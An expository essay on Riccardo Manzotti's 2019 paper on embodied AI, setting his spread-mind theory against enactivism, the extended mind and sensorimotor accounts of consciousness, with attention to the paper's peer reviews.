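# Riccardo Manzotti on Embodied AI, Enactivism and Consciousness

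## Embodied cognition, enactivism and the question Manzotti asks about robots

Riccardo Manzotti is an Italian philosopher who works on consciousness and artificial intelligence (AI). His paper "Embodied AI beyond Embodied Cognition and Enactivism", published in July 2019, is about whether a computer program that has no mind would gain one if it had a body. Philosophers and roboticists have argued over this since the 1980s. Researchers in embodied AI, who build intelligence through a body acting in an environment rather than through computation alone, have often thought that a body supplies at least part of what programs lack. Manzotti thinks nobody has explained why a body would do this. His own theory, the spread mind, is that a person's experience of an object is the object itself, which is outside the body.

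Manzotti came to the question from engineering. According to his *CV*, he took a degree in electronic engineering at the University of Genoa in 1994 and a doctorate in robotics there in 2000. In 2002 he won an Italian research grant to design an experiment to measure conscious behaviour in a robot. He worked on artificial vision before he turned to the nature of experience, according to his author page at The New York Review of Books (2017). He is now professor of theoretical philosophy at IULM University in Milan.

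The 2019 paper appeared in *Frontiers of Embodied Artificial Intelligence*, a special issue of the journal Philosophies. The guest editor, Luisa Damiano of the University of Messina, wrote in her call for papers that robots learn about their environment through their bodies, "something that programs, or computers, cannot do", and that embodied AI had become the mainstream of the field. Manzotti, however, thought that the embodied approach had so far had a limited effect on AI, and that the recent progress in recognising speech and faces had come from better algorithms, faster computers, better sensors and more data.

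### What a body might contribute

Much of the dispute concerns functionalism, the view that something is a mental state because of its causal role, whatever material plays that role. In the same way, a brick, a wedge of rubber or a bag of sand is a doorstop if it holds a door open. Functionalists say pain is whatever state results from injury and makes a person wince, complain and avoid what hurt them. On this view, if silicon chips in a robot played the role that nerve cells play in humans, the robot would be in pain too. A functionalist can therefore think bodies are very useful to minds, but has no reason to think flesh is better than any other material.

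Cognition also differs from consciousness. Cognition is what a system does with information, such as recognising, remembering and planning. Consciousness, in the sense that concerns Manzotti, is having experiences, such as seeing red or feeling pain. People often give up trying to recall an actor's name, only for it to come to them ten minutes later. Some process kept searching without their experiencing it. A robot might likewise do a great deal of cognition and experience nothing, so showing that a body helps a machine think does not show that it helps a machine feel.

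Causing a mind is different from constituting one, which means being part of what makes it up. An oven causes a cake, while flour is part of the cake. The definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* (2011) allows either, since it gives the body beyond the brain a "causal or physically constitutive role" in cognition. If the body only causes changes in the mind, anything else with the same effects would do as well, perhaps including a simulated body inside a computer. But if the body is part of what a mind consists of, a program without a body lacks something that better code could not provide.

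Robotics provides the clearest evidence that bodies matter to intelligent behaviour. A passive walker is a pair of jointed legs that walks down a gentle slope without a motor or computer. Gravity supplies the energy, each leg swings forward like a pendulum, and the lengths, weights and joints of the legs determine the timing of the step. A conventional humanoid robot has to measure its joint angles, compute the next ones and drive its motors to match, and Manzotti recalls how clumsy the result looked in Honda's Asimo. The designer of a passive walker uses the shape of the legs to do what would otherwise require code. Manzotti accepts this as good engineering, but nobody thinks the walker feels its steps, and its gait isn't evidence for or against experience.

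For engineers, that may be all embodiment needs to mean. In *Embodied AI as Science*, the cognitive scientist Tom Ziemke finds it fairly clear that embodied AI as engineering is about robots, but much less clear what it is about when the aim is to model natural intelligence. An older form of this doubt comes from the philosopher John Searle. He imagined a person who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for matching symbols, without understanding a word, and concluded that a program understands nothing either. One reply was to put the program in a robot, where sensors and motors would connect its symbols with the world. Froese and Ziemke (2009) point out in *Enactive artificial intelligence* that this reply described in essence what researchers now call embodied AI, and that Searle rejected it because he thought the robot made no substantial difference.

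### The extended mind

*The Extended Mind*, by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998), gives the best-known argument that a mind can extend beyond the head. It starts with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into slots. A player can rotate a shape in imagination, which takes about 1,000 milliseconds, or press a button that rotates it on the screen, which takes about 100 milliseconds plus another 200 to select the button. Experiments had shown that players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits, not only to place it. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. Most people would count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking. The button and screen do the same job, and the only obvious difference is that they are outside the skull. That difference can't settle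 the matter, because whether the skull is important is the question in dispute.

Clark and Chalmers generalise this into what philosophers now call the parity principle. They claim that if something outside the head does a job that everyone would readily call cognitive if it happened inside the head, then it is cognitive too.

Clark and Chalmers then extend their argument from processes to beliefs. In their example, Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in the notebook he always carries, and goes. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she searched her memory. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because he relies on the notebook as constantly as she relies on her memory and it explains his behaviour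 in the same way. Without the notebook, Otto's competence drops, just as it would if he lost part of his brain. Critics reply that the notebook only causes Otto's remembering and isn't part of it. Clark and Chalmers can answer that brain tissue also counts as part of the mind because of its causal role.

That answer is functionalist, and it suits beliefs better than experiences. Clark and Chalmers note that not every cognitive process is conscious, and allow that experiences "may be determined internally" even if beliefs are not. So the extended mind, in its original form, offers little to someone who hopes that a body would make a robot conscious. It also gives the living body no special standing, since even a notebook can be part of a mind.

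### Seeing as something a perceiver does

The psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë made a bolder claim, about experience itself. *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness* (O'Regan and Noë, 2001) starts from a gap in brain science. Even if some pattern of brain activity, such as neurons firing in step, accompanied conscious vision every time, we would not yet know why that pattern should produce an experience when oscillations elsewhere in nature produce none. We also would not know why activity in one set of nerves should feel like seeing and activity in another like hearing.

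They propose looking at what the perceiver does. Sensorimotor contingencies are the rules governing how sensory input changes as a perceiver moves. When a person walks forward, the pattern of light on the retina expands, and when she blinks, it goes blank. Sounds don't change in these ways, but turning the head changes the delay between the two ears, and moving towards a source makes the sound louder while leaving its frequency largely unchanged. On this account, seeing and hearing are both ways of exploring the world, each with a practical grasp of its own rules. Shapes also have rules. As the eye travels along a straight line, the stimulation from the line stays the same, and it would do so even if the optic nerve were scrambled. The rule therefore reflects the line and not any particular code in the brain.

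O'Regan and Noë borrow an example from Donald MacKay, an earlier theorist of perception. A hand resting on a bottle soon receives very little sensation, yet the person feels that she is holding a whole bottle. She is ready to feel smooth glass if she slides her hand a little, and a narrowing if she moves it up to the neck. MacKay thought that seeing a bottle was much the same.

This account does not restrict vision to animals. O'Regan and Noë describe a missile guidance system that tracks an enemy plane. When the missile turns left, the image of the plane shifts right and the system adjusts, so in a sense it has mastered the rules by which the image changes as it moves. But mastery is not enough for awareness. A driver deep in conversation steers by the car ahead without noticing that it is red, and with respect to the color she is no different from an automatic pilot. She becomes aware of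 the color when she also uses it in thinking, planning or talking. O'Regan and Noë apply the same condition to "a machine for that matter".

Of the views that Manzotti opposes, this is probably the most encouraging for a roboticist. It implies that a robot would be visually aware if it had the right skills and could plan with them. Whether the robot would have experiences is harder to say, because the condition concerns what it does with information. A sceptic can accept that a robot meets the condition and still ask why any feeling should come with it. O'Regan and Noë believe that the skills and their use in thought account for "just about all the rest" of what seeing is like.

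### Enactivism

Enactivists go further and tie mind to life. In *Extended Life*, the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo (2010) defines enactivism as a "framework propounding a continuity between life and embodied cognition". On this view, mind consists in what a living, self-maintaining organism does in its surroundings. The name comes from *The Embodied Mind*, a 1991 book by Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch. The book drew on work that Varela, a biologist, had done with Humberto Maturana in the 1970s on autopoiesis, the process by which a living system continually produces and maintains itself. In a cell, chemical reactions make the membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals close enough together for the reactions to continue. If this process stops for long, the cell ceases to exist, whereas a car is built in a factory and remains a car when parked.

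Enactivists try to derive meaning from this precariousness. An organism can die, so some things are good for it and others bad. Sugar dissolved in water becomes food only when there is a bacterium that lives on it and swims towards it. Enactivists call this sense-making. The organism brings about a world of things that matter to it because of what it needs to stay alive. Di Paolo added a requirement, adaptivity. Self-production alone either continues or stops, so for things to go better or worse for an organism, it must also be able to detect that it is drifting towards trouble and correct its course.

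Enactivists have since put more emphasis on the whole living body, including hunger, fatigue, hormones, heartbeat and emotion. They hold that these help to constitute human experience in a way that no other material could simply take over, which conflicts with functionalism. They point out, for example, that a hill looks steeper to a person carrying a heavy pack. But such facts show only that the body affects perception, which even a functionalist who thinks perception happens entirely in the brain can accept. To show that the body helps to constitute experience, enactivists also need the argument about life.

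Manzotti's opponents disagree with one another. The philosopher Michael Wheeler argued in 2009 that enactivism and the extended mind cannot both be true, because if mind extends exactly as far as life, and life stops at the organism's membrane, no notebook can be part of a mind. Di Paolo agreed that the two are incompatible but thought Wheeler's reasons were wrong. Enactivists in Varela's tradition also criticize O'Regan and Noë. Skilled exploration requires an agent, and Froese and Ziemke argue that rules linking movement to sensation do not explain how an agent comes to exist.

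### Why many enactivists doubt that robots have minds

Froese and Ziemke apply the same complaint to robots. In a closed sensorimotor loop, a robot's movements change what its sensors pick up, and the sensors guide its next movements. They call such a loop "necessary but not sufficient" for a perspective from which anything matters to the robot. A thermostat has a simple loop of this kind, but the goal of keeping a certain temperature belongs to whoever set the dial. A more elaborate design does not obviously help. Froese and Ziemke discuss a robot whose behavior changes in response to two extra inputs meant to encode hunger and thirst. They think it is only a figure of speech to say that this robot wants a drink.

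Froese and Ziemke base their account of what is missing largely on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who compared an organism with a target-seeking torpedo. The torpedo exists whether or not its mechanism is running, but the organism, Jonas wrote, "has to keep going, because to be going is its very existence". Froese and Ziemke call the torpedo's way of existing "being by being" and the organism's "being by doing", and they hold that only a system of the second kind has goals of its own. They think engineers would need to create the conditions under which a system produces itself and regulates its own survival, but would not need to copy a human body in detail. They admit that a robot with a full metabolism is impractical, if not impossible.

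They concede more in a footnote, where they say that metabolism does not logically entail a meaningful perspective, and that linking the two does not solve the "hard problem" of why there is anything it is like to be a living thing. They ask readers to judge the claim by how coherent it makes the rest of the theory. That is reasonable for a research programme, but it leaves the step from life to experience as an assumption.

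Froese was still dissatisfied ten years later. In an essay for the same Philosophies issue as Manzotti's paper, he and Shigeru Taguchi wrote that neither deep neural networks nor cognitive robotics fundamentally addresses the problem of meaning. They also criticized enactivism, arguing that if life and mind are deterministic physical processes, physics alone determines what an organism does, and what things mean to it makes no difference. To solve this, they suppose that nature is physically indeterminate at the scale of living things, which is a large assumption to make in defense of a theory of mind.

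Manzotti and these enactivists therefore agree that sensors, motors and a clever controller are not enough for a mind. Froese and Ziemke think the robot falls short because it is not alive and so cannot die. Manzotti sees no reason why a process should matter more because it belongs to a living organism. He also thinks the enactivists' notion of a body is circular, because it relies on the agents and actions it is supposed to explain.

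## Why Manzotti thinks having a body does not explain having a mind

Manzotti (2019), in *Embodied AI beyond Embodied Cognition and Enactivism*, gives defenders of embodiment two options and argues that neither explains how a machine could have a mind. If they hold that a body matters because of the job it does, they are functionalists, and anything that did the same job, perhaps including a program, would work equally well. If they hold instead that a body is part of what a mind consists of, whatever job it does, they must say what sets bodies apart from other physical objects without mentioning minds. Otherwise, they assume what they set out to explain.

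He had held most of this view for years. In *Does functionalism really deal with the phenomenal side of experience?*, a short commentary on O'Regan and Noë's theory of vision, Manzotti and Sandini (2002) complained that sensorimotor contingencies looked like functionalism renamed. They also doubted that anyone could define such contingencies objectively, without an outside observer to interpret them.

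The journal published its reviews of the 2019 paper, which include some of the best objections to it. None of the three reviewers recommended the draft Manzotti submitted in April 2019. He revised it heavily, so their comments on that draft do not always apply to the published text. Reviewer 2, who had defended enactivism at length, accepted the new version but still wished Manzotti had engaged more deeply with enactivist arguments. Reviewer 1 sent a long list of further questions, and the record contains no second report from Reviewer 3.

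### The body as a convenience

A robot hand with steel fingers has to compute how firmly to squeeze each object, while a soft hand takes the shape of whatever it grips. Manzotti accepts that the soft hand is better engineering, but he thinks it only moves some of the work from the computer to the fingers.

His main example is James Watt's governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. The engine turns a spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying an iron ball. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward and upward, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve, so the engine slows down. When it runs too slowly, the balls drop and the valve opens. The arms obey the equation

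θ″ = (nω)² sin θ cos θ − (g/l) sin θ − rθ′

where θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, θ′ and θ″ are its velocity and acceleration, ω is the engine's speed, n is the gearing between engine and spindle, g is gravity, l is the length of the arms, and r is friction. On the right-hand side, the spin flings the arms outward, gravity pulls them back, and friction stops them from swinging forever. The arms settle where the spin and gravity balance, at cos θ = g/(l n²ω²). If they are half a metre long and the spindle turns as fast as the engine, they settle at about 44 degrees when the engine makes 50 turns a minute, and at about 60 degrees when it makes 60. Each speed in the working range therefore has its own angle, and each angle has its own valve setting.

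A computer can do the same job. A sensor reads the engine's speed, a program calculates the valve setting, and a motor moves the valve. Opponents of computational theories of mind like the governor because it seems to contain no symbols and no separate steps of calculation. Manzotti replies that the electronic activity in a chip is as physical as the swing of the iron balls and that both carry out the same feedback loop, so he sees no reason to call only the governor embodied.

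This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a loop is special just because it runs through the body and the world. It does not answer Froese and Ziemke, who would say that neither device is alive or has anything at stake in the engine's speed.

A functionalist can also give the body a larger role than Manzotti suggests. In reply to their commentators, O'Regan and Noë added the notions of "bodiliness" and "grabbiness". Perception of a book on the table has bodiliness because moving the head changes the input from the book, whereas it makes no difference to awareness of a book in the next room. It has grabbiness because the book draws the eyes if it suddenly moves. O'Regan and Noë define both notions in functional terms, and they say that a robot that had both and also used its skills in thought and planning would have experiences. Yet they also hold that only a creature with a body like ours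 could have inputs and outputs related as ours are. If so, the body matters a great deal, but only because of the relations it makes possible. To answer them, Manzotti needs to show that something other than a body could supply those relations.

### Simulating the body and its world

He tries to do so with what he calls the massive simulation hypothesis. Suppose a robot steers around the furniture in a room, and programmers accurately simulate everything about the room that affects what the robot does. They then add the robot's wheels, sensors and controller to the program. When the simulated robot hits a simulated chair, its simulated sensors change as the real ones would. The computer running the program is a physical object, and Manzotti holds that its electronic activity has the same functional structure as the robot in its room. A functionalist must then say that the simulation has whatever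 cognition the robot had, even though no physical robot is moving.

Manzotti acknowledges that his argument depends on functionalism. Anyone who thinks the mind involves something more than function (his example is consciousness) can reject the conclusion. Reviewer 1 advised him to declare at the start that he was a functionalist, but his own theory is incompatible with functionalism. He wants to show that people cannot rely on functionalism and also give the body a special place.

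He draws the same conclusion from the parity principle. Clark and Chalmers used it to extend the mind outward, from Inga's memory to Otto's notebook. Manzotti points out that processes can also move inward. If Otto learned his notebook by heart, the address would serve the same function in his head as it did on paper, and a pencil calculation could take place in a brain or a computer. The principle as Clark and Chalmers state it covers only the outward move. The inward move follows from the functionalism behind the principle, which holds that location never matters. Clark and Chalmers could accept both moves, but the argument is a problem for people who cite the extended mind in support of a stronger view of the body's role.

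The philosopher Shaun Gallagher, who defends embodied cognition, had already warned of this danger in an essay for The Philosophers' Magazine. He called some of his colleagues "body snatchers", after the story in which aliens replace people with copies. His main targets, Alvin Goldman and Frederique de Vignemont, count cognition as embodied if it reuses brain representations that originally served to sense or move the body. For example, when people hear the word "lick", a brain area involved in moving the tongue becomes active. Gallagher complains that this leaves only a "body in the brain". He argues that hunger can affect judgement, and cites a 2011 study in which judges' favourable rulings fell from about 65 percent in the early morning to nearly zero before lunch, then recovered afterwards. Other researchers have disputed that hunger explains the pattern. Even if it does, hunger may affect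 judges only by affecting their brains. Manzotti thinks the body snatchers' view will prevail unless someone gives a better reason why the body is special.

Reviewer 3 thought that simulation did not have the consequences Manzotti drew from it. To simulate a driver changing gear, programmers would have to copy the hands, the legs, their nerves and the car, which would be "a mere duplication of the embodiment in silico". The reviewer also mentioned conversation, where the length of a silence affects how people interpret what someone said. That timing is not inside any one person's head, so a simulation would need a second speaker. This reply shows that some cognition may depend on how a body and its surroundings are organised. But the reviewer allowed that a program could have that organisation, which is most of what Manzotti wanted to establish.

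Thompson and Cosmelli (2011), in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, make a similar point about the thought experiment of a brain kept alive in a vat. They argue that any vat that could do this would be a surrogate body, so the brain would still belong to an embodied agent. Unlike Reviewer 3, they hold that consciousness requires a living body, so they need to explain why a simulated body would not be enough.

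Reviewer 2 doubted that programmers could simulate every body. Unless nature has a smallest level, a simulation will always omit some finer detail, which in some circumstances could change what the agent does. In the published text, Manzotti allows for omissions, because he requires accuracy only in the respects relevant to the agent. But it may be very hard to know which those are.

Mog Stapleton (2016) describes two experiments in *Leaky Levels and the Case for Proper Embodiment* that show how hard this is. In 1997 Adrian Thompson used artificial evolution to configure a computer chip for a task. The circuit that evolved exploited physical quirks of the chip and depended on some cells that had no connection to its main part, so copying only the connected part would have lost the behaviour. The other experiment used simulated evolution to produce controllers for robots that had to approach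 a white triangle and avoid a white square. Controllers that included a model of the gases that brain cells use for signalling reached successful solutions in fewer generations than controllers without it.

Stapleton concludes that nobody can cleanly separate the program from the hardware in evolved systems, and that an artificial mind may need much of what engineers dismiss as mere implementation. This does not require living matter to have any special power. Stapleton allows that other materials could in principle perform the same functions if they matched the body in enough detail, and the gas in the robot experiment was itself a computer model. The evidence suggests that Manzotti's simulation would be far harder to build than he implies, but not that it is impossible.

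Manzotti's examples of robots are now dated. In 2019 he wrote that the humanoid iCub ran code that people had written almost entirely by hand, and that the robot dog SpotMini moved smoothly under conventional controllers. Reviewer 3 offered the Roomba vacuum cleaner as a success of the embodied tradition, but Manzotti called it no more embodied than a washing machine. He told Reviewer 1 that a truly embodied machine would get its structure from its own development in an environment. Boston Dynamics has since used reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error learning, to train parts of its robot dog's walking controller in simulation. In August 2025 the company and the Toyota Research Institute showed the humanoid Atlas walking and handling objects under the control of a single neural network, which had learned from human demonstrations. Learned controllers come closer to Manzotti's standard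 than iCub did, although some of them learned in a simulated body.

### What makes a physical object a body

Someone who rejects functionalism can ignore the simulation, but then has to explain why a human body differs in kind from a chemical plant, which may be just as complex. Answering that bodies act is circular, because a movement is an action only if an agent meant to make it, and agents and meanings are what the theory was supposed to explain. A leg may make much the same movement when a doctor taps the knee as when its owner kicks a ball, but only the kick is an action. Manzotti finds this circularity in the enactivists' own definitions, such as Marek McGann's "acting is behaving and meaning it". He thinks words like "sensor" and "stimulus" have the same fault. The sun warms a rock, but nobody calls sunlight a stimulus for the rock, because nobody takes the rock to be a perceiver.

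A theory can avoid the circle by starting with a body that already feels. *Functional body and sentient body*, a paper on phenomenology, distinguishes a body that merely moves and acts from one that is the seat of consciousness, and grounds mental states in the sentient body. This approach may describe human life well, but it can't use the body to explain sentience, because it assumes the body is already sentient.

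Reviewer 2 had a better answer, that enactivists define the body through autopoiesis, or self-production. This definition separates living bodies from rocks, corpses and present-day robots. In the published paper, Manzotti still objects that the enactivists' notions of "self-individuation" and "sense-making" presuppose subjects. This is plausible for sense-making, but a chemist can describe a cell's self-production without mentioning agents or purposes, so the charge of circularity fails against the definition of a living body.

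Manzotti accepts autopoiesis, or self-production, as an account of how organisms are organised, but sees no compelling reason to think it is anything more. He describes the enactivists' insistence that life makes the difference as a form of vitalism, and quotes the enactivist John Stewart, who wrote that "the great divide comes between matter and living organisms". The label is unfair if it suggests a life force beyond physics, because enactivists appeal to a physical organisation. But they still have to explain why that organisation should bring experience with it, a gap that Froese and Ziemke conceded.

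The reviewers disagreed about what kind of property autopoiesis is. Reviewer 3 said that it is functionally defined. If so, a detailed enough simulation could have it, and the enactivist would be relying on functionalism again. Reviewer 2 said that it concerns organisation and not function, and that it makes living and artificial systems essentially different. That would support a distinction between organisms and present robots, but it would not show that the distinction matters to consciousness.

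Manzotti calls the assumption that the body has a special status "body-ism". He compares it with the homunculus, the little man in the head who supposedly watches the images the brain produces. The little man explains nothing, because his own ability to see would need explaining too. Manzotti thinks embodied theories have replaced him with a bigger one, the body. These theories let the mind extend into tools and surroundings but keep the body at its centre, and he suspects this is because the body contains the brain. Reviewer 2 replied that the body supports behaviour in many other ways, and that there are good arguments for putting it at the centre. One is that the organism, unlike its surroundings, has to keep itself alive. Other enactivists, such as Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, treat body and environment as equal partners, so the accusation doesn't apply to all enactivists.

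Reviewers 2 and 3 both accused Manzotti of attacking a straw man. Reviewer 3 knew of nobody who thought the body was metaphysically special, and said that researchers often claim only that some important parts of cognition lie outside the brain. The complaint is fair when applied to those researchers, though Manzotti's argument does little to undermine their claim, because he agrees that bodies are useful. It is weaker in the case of Thompson and Cosmelli, who hold that consciousness requires a living body.

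### Constitution, necessity and zombies

Manzotti has another objection to the strong view, which would apply even if the body were perfectly defined. He argues that constitution is epiphenomenal. A cause changes what happens, but constitution is not causation, so if the body only constitutes the mind, this makes no difference to what an AI system does. Reviewer 1 offered a pen as a counterexample, since it is made of plastic and ink and needs both to write. Manzotti answered that the plastic and ink do the same things whether or not they constitute a pen.

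Manzotti is right that constitution itself causes nothing, but it doesn't follow that the things it relates have no effects. Reviewer 3 observed that a table consists of legs and a top, and that nothing about this is epiphenomenal. The table holds up the plates because its legs and top do. If a mind consisted of bodily activity, it would likewise have the effects of that activity. Identity, the relation Manzotti prefers, causes nothing either. For example, the fact that the morning star is the evening star has no effects. So if the objection defeats constitution, it defeats his own theory too.

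Manzotti also argues that a computer can produce the smooth walk that a passive walker gets from the shape of its legs. Such legs are therefore not necessary for walking smoothly, and he takes this to count against the claim that they constitute anything. But a bronze statue consists of bronze even though the sculptor could have used marble. In the same way, one robot's walking may consist partly of the swing of its legs, even though another robot walks by computing every step. After Reviewer 1 noticed this problem, Manzotti changed his claim that constitution does not hold where something is unnecessary to the claim that it does not follow. Reviewer 2 added that we cannot expect science to prove that there is no other way of doing something. Astronomers could calculate the movements of the heavens with the earth at the centre, but they put the sun there because it makes a better explanation.

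The argument works better against a narrower claim. Many enactivists say that a living body helps make up a human mind, and also that a robot without a living body has no mind. The first claim does not support the second, which makes a living body necessary for any mind. One bronze statue is no evidence that all statues need bronze. Similarly, even if human minds consist partly of living bodies, other minds might not.

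Manzotti's last objection concerns zombies, which in philosophy are imaginary beings that are physically just like us but have no experiences. Philosophers usually use them to argue against theories that explain experience by brain activity, since it seems conceivable for the activity to occur without the experience. Manzotti instead imagines embodied zombies, in a case where two identical bodies deal with their surroundings in identical ways but only one has a mind. Reviewer 2 replied that enactivism rules this out, because the same embodiment and organisation would entail the same experience. Manzotti says this begs the question, since enactivists have to show that the entailment holds, not just postulate it.

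He has a point, because limbs and surroundings are physical too, and it is no clearer why they should give rise to experience than why neurons should. Rupert, in *Embodiment, Consciousness, and Neurophenomenology*, likewise finds that appeals to bodily processes make no progress on the hard problem. But zombies are a problem for any theory that explains experience by something physical, whether or not the theory appeals to the body. Manzotti rules them out by identifying an experience with a certain physical thing, and an enactivist could do the same with a different physical thing.

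## The spread mind and how it differs from enactivism

Manzotti's theory revises one proposed in the 1950s by philosophers such as U. T. Place and J. J. C. Smart, who held that an experience is identical with a process in the brain. Manzotti agrees that an experience is identical with something physical, but not with a brain process. When a woman looks at an apple, she experiences something red, round and shiny. The apple has these properties and no process in her brain does, so Manzotti concludes that her experience is identical with the apple.

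Manzotti (2016), in *Experiences are Objects. Towards a Mind-object Identity Theory*, points out that the brain theory combines the claims that consciousness is physical and that it is inside the body. Someone who believes that everything is physical has to accept the first claim but can reject the second. Manzotti calls the resulting theory mind-object identity, or the spread mind.

He makes the same comparison against enactivists. When people look at an apple, their eyes move and light changes a pigment in their retinas, but they see neither of these things. Manzotti argues that if seeing consisted of such events, experience would consist of things that nobody experiences. An enactivist could describe seeing more abstractly, as a pattern in how sensory input changes with movement. O'Regan and Noë, for example, explained seeing a straight line by stimulation that stays constant during movement.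 Manzotti replies that a sound or a taste can also stay constant while a person moves, yet neither seems like a line.

### The premise behind the argument

This argument needs the premise that an experience must itself have the properties the person experiences. In *The boundaries and location of consciousness as identity theories deem fit*, Manzotti (2021) says that consciousness is identical with whatever physical phenomenon has the same properties. He compares this with the discovery that temperature is the average kinetic energy of molecules, but he does not defend the principle he relies on, that things with the same properties are identical.

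Many philosophers reject the premise, because something can be about red without being red, such as the word "red" printed in black ink. Smart argued in 1959 that the experience of seeing an orange patch is not itself orange. Functionalists define an experience by its causal role, and a state can help someone pick out ripe apples without being red. Enactivists think of perceiving as an activity, like moving a hand over a bottle, and an activity need not resemble what it explores.

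Reviewer 1 raised a related doubt about the 2019 paper. Scientists may explain how people see colors in terms of distances, light rays and eye movements, but this is a choice of method and need not be a claim about what colors are. The reviewer asked whether Manzotti had confused the method with the claim. Manzotti replied only that his own theory, later in the paper, would address this.

Manzotti does have an answer to the distinction between a thing and what it is about. He says that nobody has ever observed the content of a physical object. Someone who opens a memory chip finds circuits and no photographs. A picture appears only when the chip drives a screen, and the screen is just another colored object. This is true, but a chip may store a photograph because of how its circuits got into their present state and what they can produce, and nobody would expect to see that by looking at the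 circuits. Manzotti also observes that people who try to attend to their experience of an apple find only the apple. His opponents would expect that too, if having the experience is a way of being aware of the apple. The mismatch between brains and apples therefore refutes the brain theory only for someone who already accepts his premise.

### Objects relative to a body

The same apple can look different to two people, and it is hard to see how two different experiences could both be identical with one apple. Manzotti answers by changing the idea of an object. He holds that every property people experience is relative, as speed is. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moving fast relative to the ground, and both are physical facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks.

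Manzotti's main example is color. After staring at a bright red patch for thirty seconds, a person sees a grey patch as blue-green, because the eye's receptors for red have tired. Manzotti says the patch is grey relative to rested eyes and blue-green relative to tired ones, and that neither is its one true color, whereas people usually say the blue-green is only in the mind. Similarly, a computer screen can be white relative to someone half a metre away and a grid of red, green and blue dots relative to someone a centimetre away.

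A relative object is an object with the properties it has in relation to another physical object. The apple relative to one person's body and the apple relative to another's are different relative objects, so each can be identical with a different experience. Manzotti says that the banana someone sees and the banana she tastes are different objects, which people treat as one partly because they can eat the banana only once.

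Manzotti holds that a person's mind at any moment is the collection of objects that exist relative to her body, as a car has a speed relative to the ground. He accepts the strange consequence that when someone sees the Andromeda galaxy, her experience is millions of light years from her body. Likewise, when Jack's mouth waters at the sight of an apple, Jack is the apple at that moment, and he makes his body salivate. Manzotti thinks there is only an apple that exists relative to Jack's body and no separate subject to have experiences, so he does not think the apple has them either.

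The comparison with velocity shows that a property can be both relative and physical, but not that the red people see belongs to apples rather than to people's responses to them. The comparison also fails in one of Manzotti's own cases, a ruby on a distant planet where nobody has eyes. A car has a speed relative to a distant mountain whether or not it ever affects the mountain, but Manzotti says that the ruby has no color until someone sees it through a telescope. Once someone does, he says, the ruby was red when the light left it, perhaps before the observer was born. He denies that anything goes back in time, because the property remains undefined until the process from ruby to observer is complete.

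### The dam and the lake

Brain damage impairs experience, which seems to be a good reason to think that experience is in the brain. Manzotti replies with an analogy. Damming a river creates a lake, and demolishing the dam drains it, yet no part of the dam is part of the lake. Manzotti says that the body is like the dam and experience is like the lake. In hemineglect, damage to one side of the brain leaves people behaving as though half of their surroundings had disappeared. On his account, the damage removes the conditions under which the objects in that half exist relative to the body.

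The analogy explains how a body could be necessary for a mind without being part of it. It doesn't show that the body actually has this role, because someone who thinks experience is in the brain can explain hemineglect just as well. Manzotti allows that consciousness might turn out to be in the body, and objects only to assuming this from the start.

Reviewer 2 asked why Manzotti dismissed embodiment if he thought the body was necessary after all. The reviewer also asked what about the body makes experience possible, and suspected that a full answer would lead back to the enactivists' biology. In the published paper, Manzotti says that the body is necessary only as the object to which other objects are relative. That object happens to be a living body, but it might have been a machine. This separates him from the enactivists, but he still has to explain why the objects relative to a human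 body make up a mind when those relative to a rock presumably do not.

In the same paper he calls his position "em-world-ment", to contrast it with embodiment. He compares the mind to a hurricane and the brain to its eye, which has to be there for the hurricane to happen but contains no storm. He later called the assumption that the mind must start in the middle of the body and spread outward, if it spreads at all, the "fallacy of the center". He complains that Clark and Chalmers, who opened their paper by asking where the mind stops and the rest of the world begins, took for granted where the mind starts.

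He thinks this assumption led philosophers to invent intentionality, the supposed power of mental states to be about things. If the experience of an apple is the apple itself, it does not need to be about the apple. He compares intentionality to epicycles, the extra circles astronomers added to planetary orbits because they had put the earth at the center.

The charge of fallacy is fair against people who merely assume that the mind has its center in the body, but many enactivists argue for this claim from the organism's need to keep itself alive. Manzotti's own theory also has a center, because the body determines which objects belong to a person's mind. He uses this to explain why people see the world from where their bodies are.

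### Identity without the brain

Reviewer 2 thought that some enactivists had reached much the same position as Manzotti, and asked whether constitution and identity might differ only in terminology. Manzotti replied that identity is "metaphysically necessary" and constitution is not. The bronze in a statue could have existed without the statue, as a shapeless lump. But the morning star could not have existed without the evening star, because they are one planet. Likewise, if an experience is a relative apple, neither could exist without the other, which rules out zombies.

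This is more than a difference in words, but if an experience were identical with a brain process or a bodily activity, it would be just as inseparable from that process or activity.

Myin and Zahnoun (2018), in *Reincarnating the Identity Theory*, propose such an alternative, identifying experiences with interactions between an organism and its environment. Manzotti agrees with them that an identity theory need not be about the brain. But he thinks organisms' activities are not varied enough to match all the shades of color people see, and that these activities, as functional patterns, lack the properties of the things people experience. He also accuses Myin and Zahnoun of circularity and of keeping the body at the center. In a table comparing seven identity theories, he lists drawbacks for the other six and "None" for his own.

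Myin and Zahnoun also try to match experience with something that has its properties, but they start from different properties. They describe experience as "perspectival, subjective and affect-laden", and say that an organism's activities fit this description because those activities have a value related to its needs. An apple may be tempting to a hungry person and revolting to someone who feels sick. Manzotti can say that the apple is tempting relative to one body and revolting relative to the other, but then the body's condition explains the difference, much as Myin and Zahnoun would expect. They could also answer the point about colors by saying that an interaction includes the light and the colored surface, so it can vary as finely as the light and surface do. They argue, too, that if experience is identical with something, there is no further problem of how it arises from that thing.

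Mike Beaton's theory is closer still to Manzotti's. In *Towards a Scientifically Tractable, Direct Realist, Sensorimotor Account of Experience*, Beaton (2013) argued that sensorimotor theorists should stop assuming that experience corresponds to processes in the head. He held that the apple someone sees is part of her experience of it. This is a form of direct realism, the view that people perceive things themselves and not mental images of them. In *Sensorimotor Direct Realism*, Beaton (2016) describes objects as "a kind of collaboration between the world and the perceiver".

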